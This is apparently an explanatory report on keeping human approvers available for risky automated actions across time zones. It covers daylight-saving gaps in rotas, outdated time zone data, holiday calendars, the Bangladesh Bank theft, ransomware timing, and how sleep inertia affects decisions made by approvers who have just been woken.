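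The gap occurs on many more days if someone reads "CET" literally and sets the European shift to UTC+1 instead of Europe/Paris. The shift then stays at 06:00–18:00 UTC all year, and the same hour is uncovered whenever California is on summer time, which is 238 days in 2027.

Scheduling software can put a shift in the wrong time zone by default. *How shifts are affected by Daylight Saving Time (DST)*, from the on-call software company xMatters, explains that a shift automatically takes the time zone of whoever created it. A manager in London who sets up a shift for colleagues in Seattle could therefore put it on London time. In *Is it necessary to change on call schedules for Daylight Savings*, a customer of PagerDuty, another on-call software company, described a similar case. One Sunday in March, the Californian shifts appeared to start at 09:30 instead of 08:30. At least one schedule was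 set to Indian time, which would explain the error because India does not change its clocks. PagerDuty's *Time Zone Settings* recommends telling everyone on a rota which time zone it uses.

### Could new laws change the dates?

As of early December 2026, the clock-change dates for 2027 still stood, although politicians on both sides of the Atlantic want to abolish the changes. The US House of Representatives voted 308 to 117 in July for permanent summer time in most of the country. The Senate had not scheduled a vote by late November (Khalil and Jaime, 2026, *Permanent daylight saving time on Congress table again*). American clocks will go forward on 14 March unless the bill becomes law first (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Trump vows to fight on as clock ticks*).

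The European Parliament voted in 2019 to end the clock changes, but member states have not agreed on which time to keep. A study commissioned by the European Commission is due by the end of 2026. International Business Times' *Clocks Go Back an Hour Across Europe* (2026) describes any change to the system as unlikely before 2027 or 2028. Lithuania, which takes over the presidency of the EU Council in January 2027, has made an agreement a priority, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ο Τζιτζικώστας επιμένει στην κατάργηση αλλαγής της ώρας*.

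Abolishing clock changes would not necessarily help this rota. If only one side stops changing its clocks, a gap of a few weeks becomes a gap of several months. This already affects any company whose Pacific site is in Vancouver. Most of British Columbia now stays at UTC−7 all year, so a Vancouver shift from 10:00 to 22:00 always ends at 05:00 UTC. The European shift starts at 06:00 UTC all winter, which leaves one hour uncovered every day from 25 October 2026 to 27 March 2027, or 154 hours in total. The rota would work again without adjustment if Europe also chose permanent summer time.

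### Fixing the shifts in UTC

One remedy, which the incident.io guide recommends, is to define every shift in UTC and let people's local hours move. The Europeans would take 06:00–18:00 UTC and the Californians 18:00–06:00, so no clock change could open a gap on the rota.

The inconvenience falls on the people working. In summer the European shift would run from 08:00 to 20:00 local time and the Californian one from 11:00 to 23:00. Employees with children to collect may find these hours hard, and someone used to finishing at 22:00 may forget the change and leave an hour early, so that nobody covers an hour the rota shows as staffed. Hyperping's *Follow-the-sun on-call*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, lists a single global time zone among common pitfalls for this reason.

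Shorter shifts are more likely to stay within reasonable hours when the clocks change. GitLab's *Pagerduty*, a page in the software company's handbook, describes a support rota defined in UTC, with an American shift from 16:00 to midnight. For someone in California, that is 09:00 to 17:00 in summer and 08:00 to 16:00 in winter, which most people would accept. UTC is a good choice when every site's hours are reasonable in both seasons, as they only just are in the 12-hour rota.

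### Overlapping the shifts

A company can instead lengthen one shift so that it still meets the next in the weeks when only one site has changed its clocks. If the Californians always stay until 23:00, the rota has no gap in any week of 2027. However, this makes each of their shifts 13 hours long and adds 365 hours of duty a year to cover 21 missing hours. In the other weeks, the extra hour gives the two sites time for a proper handover. The incident.io guide suggests an overlap of 15 to 30 minutes for handovers, but that would leave at least half of the missing hour uncovered.

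It is cheaper to move the Californian shift an hour later, to 11:00–23:00, only in the weeks when the time difference between the sites is an hour smaller than usual. This uses the hour in which both sites would otherwise be on duty. Two shifts at the edges of these periods still can't be the usual 12 hours. The one that begins on 30 October has to last 13 hours because Europe's clocks change during it, and the one that begins on 27 March needs to last only 11.

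GitLab saw the same edge effect when it moved a three-region rota by an hour for a week in October 2022. According to GitLab's *2022-10-17* (2022), the Asia-Pacific shift was seven hours long on the first day, and the plan allowed for nine hours on the last. The engineer in charge estimated the editing at five minutes, but also needed agreement from all three regions and had to move the job that produces handover reports, which ran on a separate schedule. The work is small, but someone has to remember to do it twice a year, when the clocks change.

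### Scanning the rota ahead

A program can find the gaps in advance by checking each minute of the coming year:

```
for each minute of the next 370 days, counted in UTC:
    on_duty = 0
    for each site on the rota:
        local = convert(minute, site.named_zone)
        if local is within site.hours:
            on_duty = on_duty + 1
    if on_duty = 0:
        report a gap
```

This check would report the 21 gaps in the European and Californian rota if it were run on 1 January 2027. Hyperping's software checks the same 370 days before it creates a rota. An example in the company's guide shows why a shorter check is not enough. It divides the day between Sydney (10:00–18:00), London (09:00–17:00) and New York (12:00–20:00), all in local time. These shifts fit together exactly in July, so a manager who looked only at the next two weeks would see full coverage. By January, Sydney's clocks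 have gone forward an hour and the other two have gone back, so nobody is on duty from 07:00 to 09:00 UTC.

Working out the hours by hand is error-prone, even for companies that sell on-call software. xMatters' *Spring forward, Fall back* describes a London shift that begins at midnight and alternates with one in Seattle. When London's clocks go back, midnight comes an hour later in real time, so a gap opens before the shift. The page puts the start an hour earlier and the gap after the shift. The incident.io guide gives 08:00 UTC as 09:00 in London and 16:30 UTC as 11:30 in New York. The first conversion is correct only during London's summer time and the second only during New York's standard time, which never overlap.

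A scan takes almost no resources to run, but someone has to read the report and arrange cover. It also needs to run again whenever the rota or the time zone rules change. Its results are only as accurate as its copy of those rules. A scan of the Vancouver rota on 1 March 2026, before British Columbia made its decision, would have found only eight of the 154 uncovered hours in the following winter.

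Checking the rota against a second copy of the time zone rules would help catch errors. Course describes an audit job at incident.io that recalculates who is on call and compares the result with the paging system's record. Because the job uses the same logic as the scheduler, it cannot catch errors in that logic. Similarly, a scan that uses the same outdated time zone database as the pager will reproduce the pager's errors.

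If a company splits duty between Europe and California, the best choice is probably to keep local hours, check the year ahead for gaps, and move the Californian shifts during the three weeks when only one region has changed its clocks. A rota with a gap all winter, such as Vancouver's, needs different winter hours. Local holidays can remove a whole day of cover, compared with an hour for a clock change.

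### Rules that change at short notice

Governments sometimes give software companies very little notice of clock changes. The table lists recent changes with the earliest firm date for each in the sources discussed below. The public may have known about some of them earlier.

| Place | Earliest firm date | Clocks affected from | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Legal change, 9 March 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 237 |
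| Alberta | Legal change, 18 June 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 136 |
| Morocco | Database release, 8 July 2026 | 20 September 2026 | 74 |
| Paraguay | Software update, 21 January 2025 | 22 March 2025 | 60 |
| Manitoba | Announcement, 17 September 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 45 |
| Northwestern Ontario (west of 90° W) | News report, 13 October 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 19 |

All of these places gave up seasonal clock changes. The date for Paraguay comes from a list of software updates published by Oracle. ChrisD.ca's *Microsoft to Issue Software Update as Manitoba Remains on DST* (2026) reported that Manitoba's announcement left Microsoft less than four weeks to prepare the Windows update it released on 13 October. *Ontario to move northwest regions to permanent daylight time* (Casey, 2026) reported the same day that part of Ontario would follow Manitoba. Ontario published the regulation in its official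 gazette on 7 November, six days after it took effect (NetNewsLedger, *Year-round UTC-5 rule now in force west of 90th meridian*, 2026). xMatters warns customers 30 days before a clock change opens a gap, but it could not have done so for Ontario's change, which became public 19 days ahead.

Even several months' notice may not be enough. In IANA's *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026), which contained the new rules for British Columbia, Eggert warned that CLDR, a collection of data that many programs use to display times, could not handle the new rules. As a workaround, the tz database dates the change to 1 November instead of 9 March. Clocks read the same either way because the province was already on summer time. IANA (2026) used the same workaround for Alberta in July and released the data early so that other software makers could test it.

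Each product then needs its own update. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, includes a copy of the time zone data, which Lane (2026) updated for Alberta and Morocco in *pgsql*. Course's scheduler relies on PostgreSQL to convert time zones, so a company with a similar design could update its application and phones and still page people at the wrong hour if it hasn't updated PostgreSQL.

### What an outdated copy does to a staffed window

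Suppose a gate in Vancouver allows risky actions from 09:00 to 17:00 local time, and its server still has the old time zone rules. In winter the server uses UTC−8, so it opens the window at 17:00 UTC and closes it at 01:00. The staff, who are at UTC−7, work from 16:00 UTC to midnight. The gate opens an hour late, which only delays work, but it also stays open for an hour after everyone has gone home. The last safe start also moves an hour later, so a three-hour change that should begin by 14:00 local time can begin at 15:00 and run until 18:00.

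Morocco's change has the opposite effect, because its clocks went back from UTC+1 to UTC. A gate in Casablanca that still uses the old rules closes an hour before the staff leave and, more dangerously, opens an hour before they arrive.

Approvers' devices can also show the wrong time. CityNews' *Parents cheer, businesses brace as Western Canada ditches the time change* (2026) reports that some Canadians' phones did so on 1 November, which the phone company Telus blamed on how the phones update their time zone data. An approver in Winnipeg whose phone had wrongly gone back an hour would start a 09:00 shift at 10:00. Air Canada reported normal operations and said that all flights use UTC. But airports also have opening hours in local time, and Canada's air navigation service has warned that published time zone information may be inaccurate until autumn 2027.

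Installing the update doesn't always correct what people saved before it. Darren Coleman, who runs a technology firm in British Columbia, told CityNews in *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) that meeting invitations keep the time zone rules from when they were created, and that door systems with the wrong time could keep employees out of their offices. Shifts can have the same problem as invitations. If xMatters has already calculated when a shift will next begin, the shift may start at the wrong time even after the company loads the new rules, so administrators have to check it and reset it if necessary. To fix reminders, an administrator changes the shift's end time by one minute, saves it, then changes it back.

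A company can check whether a system uses the current time zone rules by converting 17:00 UTC on 4 January 2027 to Vancouver time. The result should be 10:00, and a system that gives 09:00 is using the old rules. The company should also look up who is on call at that moment, because a shift saved months ago may still be an hour off.

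## What do holidays and weekends do to a staffed window?

Clock changes leave the European and Californian rota with 21 uncovered hours in 2027. If the European site also closed for ten public holidays and nobody took over its 12-hour shifts, another 120 hours would be uncovered. For an office that closes every weekend, a Monday holiday lengthens the gap in cover from 64 hours to 88. Holidays are also harder to handle in software, because most programs take clock changes from one shared database, while each company has to work out which days its approvers will be at work.

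### Why a holiday list goes wrong

A program can't work out a site's holidays from its time zone. London and Edinburgh share the zone Europe/London, but 2 January is a bank holiday only in Scotland. In 2027 it falls on a Saturday, so the holiday moves to Monday 4 January. A gate that used the English calendar for both cities would send requests to an empty Edinburgh office that day. Holidays also differ between German states.

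Countries also have different rules for holidays that fall on a weekend. Christmas Day 2027 is a Saturday. US federal offices will close on the Friday before it, while England will have public holidays on the Monday and Tuesday after it, because Boxing Day falls on the Sunday. A company that applied the American rule in London would close its staffed window on the Friday, when people are working, and schedule approvers for the Monday and Tuesday, when they are off.

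Even holiday dates calculated from a country's own rule can be wrong. Philippine law moves non-religious holidays to the nearest Monday unless the government decides otherwise. *Proclamation No. 1105* (President of the Philippines, 2015), which lists the holidays for 2016, cites this rule but keeps Bonifacio Day on Wednesday 30 November. A program that applied the rule would have closed the office on Monday 28 November and scheduled approvers for the Wednesday.

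Copying the official list each year is safer, but governments add to it after publishing it. Christmas Day 2016 was a Sunday, and the original Philippine list did not make the Monday a holiday. *Proclamation No. 117, s. 2016* (President of the Philippines, 2016), approved on 13 December, made Monday 26 December a non-working day. A storm or a state funeral can close offices at even shorter notice.

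In many countries, officials confirm the start of Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan, only the evening before, after people have looked for the new crescent moon. Neighbouring countries may start on different days. The 2016 Philippine holiday list left out both Eid holidays, which officials would proclaim separately once they knew the dates. A company can treat both possible dates for each holiday as unstaffed until someone agrees to cover them.

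Weekends vary by country. Government offices in Bangladesh close on Friday and Saturday. The United Arab Emirates had the same weekend until 2022, when it switched to Saturday and Sunday. China turns some weekend days into working days to make up for longer holidays around Lunar New Year and in October. A gate set to open Monday to Friday would stay shut on a working Saturday, causing some delay. More dangerously, it would open on a weekday that the government had added to the holiday.

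A calendar for a gate therefore needs at least four lists for each site, and a way to admit that a date is uncertain:

```
day_status(site, date):
    if date is after site.calendar_confirmed_until:  UNKNOWN
    if date is in site.unconfirmed_dates:            UNKNOWN
    if date is in site.closures:                     CLOSED
    if date is in site.extra_working_days:           OPEN
    if weekday(date) is in site.working_weekdays:    OPEN
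    otherwise:                                       CLOSED
```

The gate should treat UNKNOWN as CLOSED unless a named person has agreed to work. Otherwise, if nobody has entered a year's holidays yet, the gate will count every weekday in that year as a working day.

### Leave, and holidays that sites share

A correct calendar shows when an office is officially open, but not who is on leave. Suppose four people can approve a deletion and their absences are independent. If each is away on 10% of ordinary working days, all four are away on one day in 10,000. Between Christmas and New Year, each might have a 60% chance of being away, which raises the chance that all four are away to 13% on days the calendar marks as normal.

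Real absences are less independent than this. Parents take leave during the same school holidays, and colleagues may each assume that someone else is staying. The Thales scheduler described earlier avoids the problem by pausing over this period. A company that can't stop for that long could connect its rota to its leave records and refuse any leave request that would remove the last approver.

A second site helps on a holiday only if it is open that day. New York's Thanksgiving is an ordinary Thursday in London, so London can cover part of it. But the last Monday in May is usually a holiday in both countries. If both offices work from 09:00 to 17:00 local time on weekdays, nobody is at work for the 83 hours between New York closing on Friday and London opening on Tuesday, compared with 59 hours on an ordinary weekend. The yearly scan for gaps would find these hours if it also checked each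 site's closures.

Different weekends help when either site can decide alone. Between them, offices in Dhaka and New York are open every day except Saturday. But they share only four working days, Monday to Thursday, which slows decisions that need both offices. Even on those days, New York opens after Dhaka closes, so a question sent from one office usually has to wait until the next day for an answer.

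### Three calendars in the Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers exploited this kind of delay to rob Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The bank held dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and moved them by sending payment orders over SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. The hackers broke into the bank's computers and sent their own orders. According to a criminal complaint from the US Department of Justice, they stole about $81 million and tried to steal nearly $1 billion.

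The stolen money went to Manila, where Monday 8 February was a holiday for Chinese New Year. The table shows the official working days in the three cities.

| February 2016 | Dhaka | New York | Manila | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Open | Open | Open | New York pays five false orders |
| Friday 5 | Weekend | Open | Open | New York's questions get no reply |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend | Staff in Dhaka discover the theft |
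| Sunday 7 | Open | Weekend | Weekend | The bank's governor hears of it |
| Monday 8 | Open | Open | Holiday | The warning reaches New York |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open | The warning reaches Manila |

Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft for Reuters. The first order arrived in New York just after 09:55 on Thursday, when it was nearly 21:00 in Dhaka and most staff had left for the weekend. Another 34 orders followed over four hours. The Fed rejected all 35 because of a formatting fault, so the hackers corrected it and sent them again. Five orders, totalling $101 million, then went through automatically.

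These orders were unusual. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none had paid an individual, as most of the new ones did. But the Fed typically looked for odd patterns the day after a payment, and its software released any order that was correctly formatted and authenticated, so the five payments could go out without a person's approval.

Fed staff questioned 12 of the orders at the end of Thursday, when it was almost 04:00 on Friday in Dhaka. The bank had an official on duty that weekend, who came in at about 10:30, found that the printer for SWIFT messages had produced nothing, and left at around 11:15 after asking colleagues to fix it. The hackers had disabled the printer, so the only person on the weekend rota had no way of knowing that the Fed had questioned the orders.

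Staff in Dhaka finally printed the messages at about 12:30 on Saturday, which was 01:30 in New York. They sent three emails to an address on the Fed's website, then tried phone and fax numbers, but the Fed monitored all of these only on weekdays. The unit that handled the account did not come in until 07:30 New York time on Monday, 54 hours after the staff in Dhaka had printed the messages.

The money was by then at a branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), which was shut for the holiday. *Bangladesh Officials Head to Manila to Seek Recovery of Bank Heist Money* (Toh, 2016) describes RCBC documents about the reopening. The bank's settlements department received warnings from Bangladesh Bank as early as 09:15 on Tuesday. The branch started processing withdrawals at 10:24, and the department first emailed the branch to request a freeze at 10:59. By 11:35 the branch had paid out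 $58.15 million, or 72% of what the thieves had sent to Manila. According to a former senator who led an inquiry, it had paid out only $15.2 million of that before 11:19, so it paid out about $43 million in the last 16 minutes.

The calendars explain why the warning arrived so late, but not why RCBC kept paying for more than two hours afterwards, on a day when everyone was at work. RCBC had frozen the accounts at 18:27 on Friday because some officials doubted the transfers, then lifted the freeze about an hour later after the branch manager vouched for them. Checking with the other banks would have been difficult, since Dhaka was on its weekend and it was 05:27 in New York when the freeze began.

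The thieves probably chose the timing deliberately. According to a lawsuit quoted by The Daily Star, they sent the orders at the start of Bangladesh's weekend so that the transfers would go through before either bank noticed. A few days before another theft in 2016, according to the Justice Department's complaint, someone using an account linked to the hackers looked up the time zone of a bank they planned to route money through.

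The other 30 orders, worth $850 million, show the value of holding an action when nobody answers. Dhaka never replied to the Fed's questions about them, and the Fed did not pay. The Fed examined them closely only by luck, because the address of the Manila branch contained the word Jupiter, also the name of an oil tanker under US sanctions.

The Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders. A hotline could have saved most of the 54 hours, although someone at RCBC would still have had to act to freeze the money. Any company whose approvals depend on another organisation needs a number like this, and should call it on a weekend to check who answers. By 2020, only $15 million of the money had come back, according to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism.

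### Automated trading during a Japanese holiday

People at Bangladesh Bank had days to intervene, but currency traders had only seconds on Thursday 3 January 2019. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) reports that the yen rose 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds, with no important news at that moment. Japanese banks were closed for a holiday. Many of them are market-makers, firms that keep prices steady by standing ready to buy and sell currency all day.

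Many private investors in Japan had bet on currencies with higher interest rates, such as the Australian dollar. Their brokers automatically close such bets by buying yen when losses reach a set limit. As the yen rose, more investors probably reached their limits, and the automatic purchases pushed it up further. Some trading programs are built to switch off in unusual conditions, which may have left even fewer sellers. The gap between buying and selling prices widened from about 0.02 yen per dollar to between 1 and 3 yen.

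The Australian dollar then fell 3% against the US dollar in about two minutes. Both currencies reversed half of the move within minutes. Traders told the Reserve Bank that banks and institutions had helped stop the fall by deciding to buy Australian dollars, though the Reserve Bank says it lacks the data to be sure.

The holiday probably made the yen's jump worse without causing it. The jump came at 09:36 in Sydney and 07:36 in Tokyo, when many Japanese traders would not have been at their desks on an ordinary Thursday either. Several earlier price shocks had occurred in the same quiet period between New York's close and Tokyo's opening. investingLive's *Forex news for Asia trading Thursday 3 January 2019* (2019) noted that this time Tokyo did not open, which left New Zealand and Australia trading alone until Singapore and Hong Kong began.

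No on-call approver could have assessed the situation in 30 seconds. An automatic limit is in effect an approval given in advance, and whoever sets it may assume a normal market. Switching off is also safe for one firm but can harm everyone else if many firms do it at once. Before a holiday, a firm can reduce the amounts its programs may trade while the usual market-makers are away.

### Do attackers wait for the weekend?

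Security companies often warn that ransomware gangs, like the thieves in Dhaka, prefer weekends and holidays. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money to restore them. Two surveys by Semperis, which sells software to protect companies' login systems, are among the most quoted evidence for this preference.

Semperis' *2024 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2024) is based on a Censuswide survey of 900 IT and security professionals in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Of these, 96% said their organisation had a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, on duty at all hours. Yet 85% of those organisations cut the team's staffing by up to 50% at weekends and holidays. Among organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, 86% reported one at a weekend or holiday. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Weekend Lull to Launch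 Ransomware Attacks* (2024), a Semperis manager said a company might have a team of only three or four people, too few for round-the-clock cover.

Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* surveyed a larger sample of 1,500 people in ten countries. Of the attacked organisations, 52% said it happened on a weekend or holiday. Of those with a security operations centre, 78% cut its staffing by at least half and 6% left nobody on duty. The most common reason, given by 62%, was employees' work-life balance, while 29% had not expected an attack. The two surveys' staffing figures aren't comparable, because a 10% cut counts towards "up to 50%" in the first but not towards "50% or more" in the second.

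The surveys are useful evidence of reduced staffing but weak evidence of attackers' preferences. Weekends and ten weekday holidays make up 114 days of the year, or 31%. If attackers chose days at random, 31% of attacks would fall on them. But Semperis counted organisations, and one that suffers several attacks has several chances to report a weekend. With *n* attacks at random times, the probability that at least one falls on a weekend or holiday is

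1 − (251/365)ⁿ

This is 53% for two attacks and 85% for five. In the 2024 survey, 74% of victims had suffered more than one attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Ransomware Study* (2024).

Attacks also last for days. One that starts on a random day and covers three consecutive days has a 57% chance of including a Saturday or Sunday. With two such attacks, the chance that at least one does is 82%. Random timing could therefore produce something close to both of Semperis's results, depending on how respondents understood the question. It could also explain part of the fall from 86% to 52%, because Semperis found fewer attacks overall in 2025 and organisations may have had fewer chances to report one at a weekend.

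Semperis has also misreported its own results. Its press release, Semperis (2025), gives the 52% as a share of all surveyed organisations, but the report applies it only to those that were attacked. BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays* repeated the error. Another Semperis page gives 60% as the share of attacks that occur at weekends and holidays, but in the 2025 report it is the share that followed events such as mergers and layoffs.

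### What records of real attacks show

Investigators' records are better evidence because they contain the time of each attack. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours in the victim's local time. Sophos defines business hours as 08:00 to 18:00 from Monday to Friday, so about 70% of launches would fall outside them if the timing were random. Launches were about three times as frequent per hour outside business hours as during them.

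Sophos found that attacks were spread almost evenly across the week, with slightly more launched on Thursdays and Fridays. Attackers seem to prefer the night to the weekend. Of 321 ransomware and other attacks dating back to January 2023, 37% began between 23:00 and 03:00.

The table compares these and other figures with what random timing would produce.

| Source | What it counts | Reported share | Share if timing were random |
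|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Ransomware launches outside business hours | 88% | 70% |
| Sophos | Attacks starting from 23:00 to 03:00 | 37% | 17% |
| Darktrace | Ransomware attacks after hours or at weekends | 76% | 70% to 76% |
| RiskRecon | Ransomware attacks from Friday to Sunday | Nearly half | 43% |
| Arctic Wolf | Security alerts at weekends | About 15% | 29% |

The Darktrace and Arctic Wolf figures come from ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks*. Darktrace's 76% is no higher than the share of the week when an office open from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays is closed. RiskRecon's figure, in Mastercard's *The 2024 State of Ransomware* (2024), is based on 1,454 attacks and suggests at most a slight preference for the end of the week.

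Seasonal data don't show a rush of attacks in the summer holidays either. Ransomware gangs often publish their victims' names, and Security Affairs' *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* reports that these posts are 30% to 40% less frequent from May to August than in October. The gangs may be taking summer holidays themselves. A post can appear weeks after the attack, so this evidence is only suggestive.

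The evidence for night attacks is stronger, though the reason for their timing is uncertain. Attackers may choose hours when nobody is watching, or they may work normal days in another time zone, since 23:00 in New York is 07:00 in Moscow in winter. Sophos, which sells round-the-clock monitoring, drew 84% of its cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so large companies with staff awake at night may see a different pattern. For a small company, the timing matters more than the reason for it, and it suggests paying for weeknight cover before Saturday afternoon cover.

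Reducing a security team at weekends may be reasonable. According to Arctic Wolf's figures, an average weekend day brings about 44% as many alerts as a weekday, so a team cut by half would have slightly fewer alerts per person than on a weekday. However, a small team takes longer to clear a sudden burst than a large one with the same load per person. If a team of two is cut to one, there is also nobody to take over when that person needs to sleep.

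Weekends and holidays can be dangerous even if attackers ignore the calendar, because they give an intruder more time. In Sophos's cases, data theft came about 79 hours after an attack began. On that schedule, an intruder who gets into a network at 17:00 on a Friday would steal data around midnight on Monday night. Staff who return at 09:00 on Monday have about 15 hours to stop the theft. If Monday is a holiday and they return at 09:00 on Tuesday, they are about nine hours too late. Someone who came in at 09:00 on the holiday, even for an hour, would still have the 15 hours, provided that they could recognise the intrusion.

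## Does a follow-the-sun rota respond better than one team on call at night?

When a request arrives at 03:00, a company can wake an approver who knows the system, or send the request to an office where it is daytime. The daytime office usually answers faster, and its staff haven't just woken up. But they may know less about the system, and the offices have to hand over duty at least twice a day. The better choice depends on how badly being woken affects the local approver and how much less the distant one knows.

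### Letting people sleep

Google uses two sites not only because night shifts harm health but also because engineers in a smaller rota stay in practice. If twelve engineers at one site take week-long turns, each is on call every twelve weeks. With six at each of two sites, each is on call every six weeks and has less time to forget how the system behaves. Google's *On-Call*, a later chapter, says that reliability must never come at the expense of an engineer's health. A 2023 talk at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, also favours follow-the-sun rotas, under the heading "Stop waking people up".

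The health argument is strongest for people who work all night. An approver who is on call at home may sleep through the night, and Google wants most on-call shifts to have no incidents. If requests arrive at random, an average of one every ten nights disturbs about 10% of nights, while an average of one a night disturbs 63%. A company that starts running its agents overnight can move from the first rate to the second without changing its rota.

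Google also argues that stress makes engineers rely on habit. If another company's system has caused the same alert three times in a week, the engineer is tempted to assume it caused the fourth. An approver woken by a fourth similar request may likewise be tempted to approve it without reading it.

### How waking up affects a decision

*Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. *Effects of sleep inertia on cognition* (Wertz, Ronda and Czeisler, 2006) measured it by having volunteers add two-digit numbers. According to CU Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation*, the nine volunteers had slept eight hours a night and practised the test hundreds of times. They still did worse just after waking than after a night without sleep (26 hours awake, according to HealthDay's *Science Probes the Awakening Brain*). The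 impairment was greatest in the first three minutes and mostly gone within ten, though traces were often detectable for up to two hours.

Adding numbers is very different from deciding whether to delete a database. Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997) describes a more realistic test by psychologists Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck. They woke 12 people with a fire alarm twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Each person then directed a truck and a helicopter against simulated forest fires in a series of three-minute games. The score was the share of trees and houses saved, minus the share that would have survived if the player had done nothing. The table compares these scores with the same people's scores when fully awake.

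| Minutes after waking | Score after deep sleep | Score after REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | 104% |

With only 12 people, the ups and downs after the first three minutes may be due to chance. The players also stayed in bed in very dim light, which probably kept them groggy longer than if they had got up. But the fall by half immediately after deep sleep is large, and it affected the kind of thinking an approver needs.

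Sleep inertia also depends on the time of night. *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment* (2008) reports on 12 adults who lived on 28-hour days in a laboratory, so that they slept at every stage of their body clock. Their sleep inertia was 3.6 times as large at a body-clock time of roughly 23:00–03:00 as at 15:00–19:00. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* puts the worst period slightly later, at 03:00–05:00, and adds that deep sleep and earlier sleep loss make the effect worse. The volunteers in the 2006 experiment had slept a full night, so their results may understate the impairment of an approver woken at 03:00.

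*Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies for the European Union's aviation safety agency. Of the 45 that measured how long people stayed impaired after waking, 36 found that they recovered within 35 minutes. The review recommends 35 minutes as an average, but it is closer to a cautious upper limit, because many of those studies found much faster recovery. In one exception, trainee doctors' reactions were slow for an hour after they woke on call. Nearly all the other studies took place in laboratories, and only two examined decision-making.

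One of those two was the fire-fighting experiment. In the other, eight of ten people failed a simulated military exercise after being woken early in the morning. They were also short of sleep, so the study can't separate the effect of waking from the effect of tiredness. An approver on the fifth night of a week with many night calls could realistically face both.

In 20 of 21 studies in the review, waking reduced speed at least as much as accuracy, often because people slowed down to avoid mistakes. An approver with plenty of time may therefore decide almost as well as usual. In 23 of 30 studies, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed, so an approver's own assurance that they are awake isn't enough to show that they can decide well.

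Waking people at night does not impair every kind of judgement. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that it did not strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Anchoring could lead a tired approver to accept whatever the agent proposes.

### Stopping an action half asleep

Experiments with self-driving cars suggest that people can perform a simple, practised action almost as soon as they wake. Fischer and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers who had been asleep took about three seconds longer than usual to take back control, and all of them managed it within the 60 seconds allowed. But they steered much worse for the next three to five minutes, straying from their lane by up to 0.25 metres more than usual, compared with 0.05 metres for drunk drivers in another study in the same simulator.

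Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, gave 24 sleep-deprived drivers 30 seconds to take over after a nap. Those woken from the deeper stages had slow brain waves typical of sleep but also a raised heart rate, probably from stress. An approver in this state might feel alert because their heart is racing. Tomzig and colleagues recommend leaving time between waking and taking over, and note that aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. They also cite a 2011 incident that injured seven passengers and involved an Air Canada first officer who had returned to duty within a minute.

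This evidence suggests that a newly woken approver can probably press a stop button but should not yet approve a deletion. A gate could therefore accept a refusal immediately but wait until 20 minutes after the approver first responds to accept an approval. In the earlier example, where waiting cost $100 an hour, this would add about $33 to each approval. The delay makes no sense for an alarm where damage grows by the minute.

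Making approval more convenient can make the problem worse, because an approver with a button on their phone can release the action during the groggiest minutes after waking. An engineer who has to find a laptop and log in spends those minutes doing so. Under the five-minute limits in the Temporal and Microsoft examples, an approver woken by a request must decide while still groggy or let the request fail.

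Companies can shorten sleep inertia a little. Fischer and colleagues rate caffeine as one of the best remedies, but caffeine gum took 6 to 12 minutes to work in a study of soldiers, and chewing it at 03:00 may make it hard to get back to sleep. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) tested five minutes of deep breathing, stretching and squats in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*. They divided 42 people into three groups and tested them after a normal night, and again after a night without sleep followed by a night with three hours of sleep. In the first 20 minutes, the exercise group reacted 49 milliseconds faster than the control group and had 2.3 fewer lapses of attention per test. The groups were small, everyone knew their treatment, and quick reactions don't guarantee good judgement. Still, the exercises are free, and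 an approver could do them while reading the request.

### Larson's case against follow-the-sun rotas

Will Larson ran a follow-the-sun rota at Uber for several years and came to regard it as a dead end. His *Don't follow the sun* is about engineers who repair outages, and some of its objections apply much less to people who approve actions.

One objection is that people are too slow for urgent repairs wherever they are. A second site saves the 5 to 10 minutes that an on-call engineer needs to connect, but Larson thinks companies should put their effort into automatic repair and practising failures in advance. The arithmetic partly supports him. A service that may be down for only 13 minutes a quarter would use up 38% to 77% of that allowance while the engineer connects, so the saving is worthwhile. But a fault that takes 15 minutes to repair exceeds the limit even if someone starts at once.

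Prior approval is different because waiting usually only delays the work, and a second site can cut an eight-hour wait to a few minutes. Automating the decision would also defeat the purpose of asking a person.

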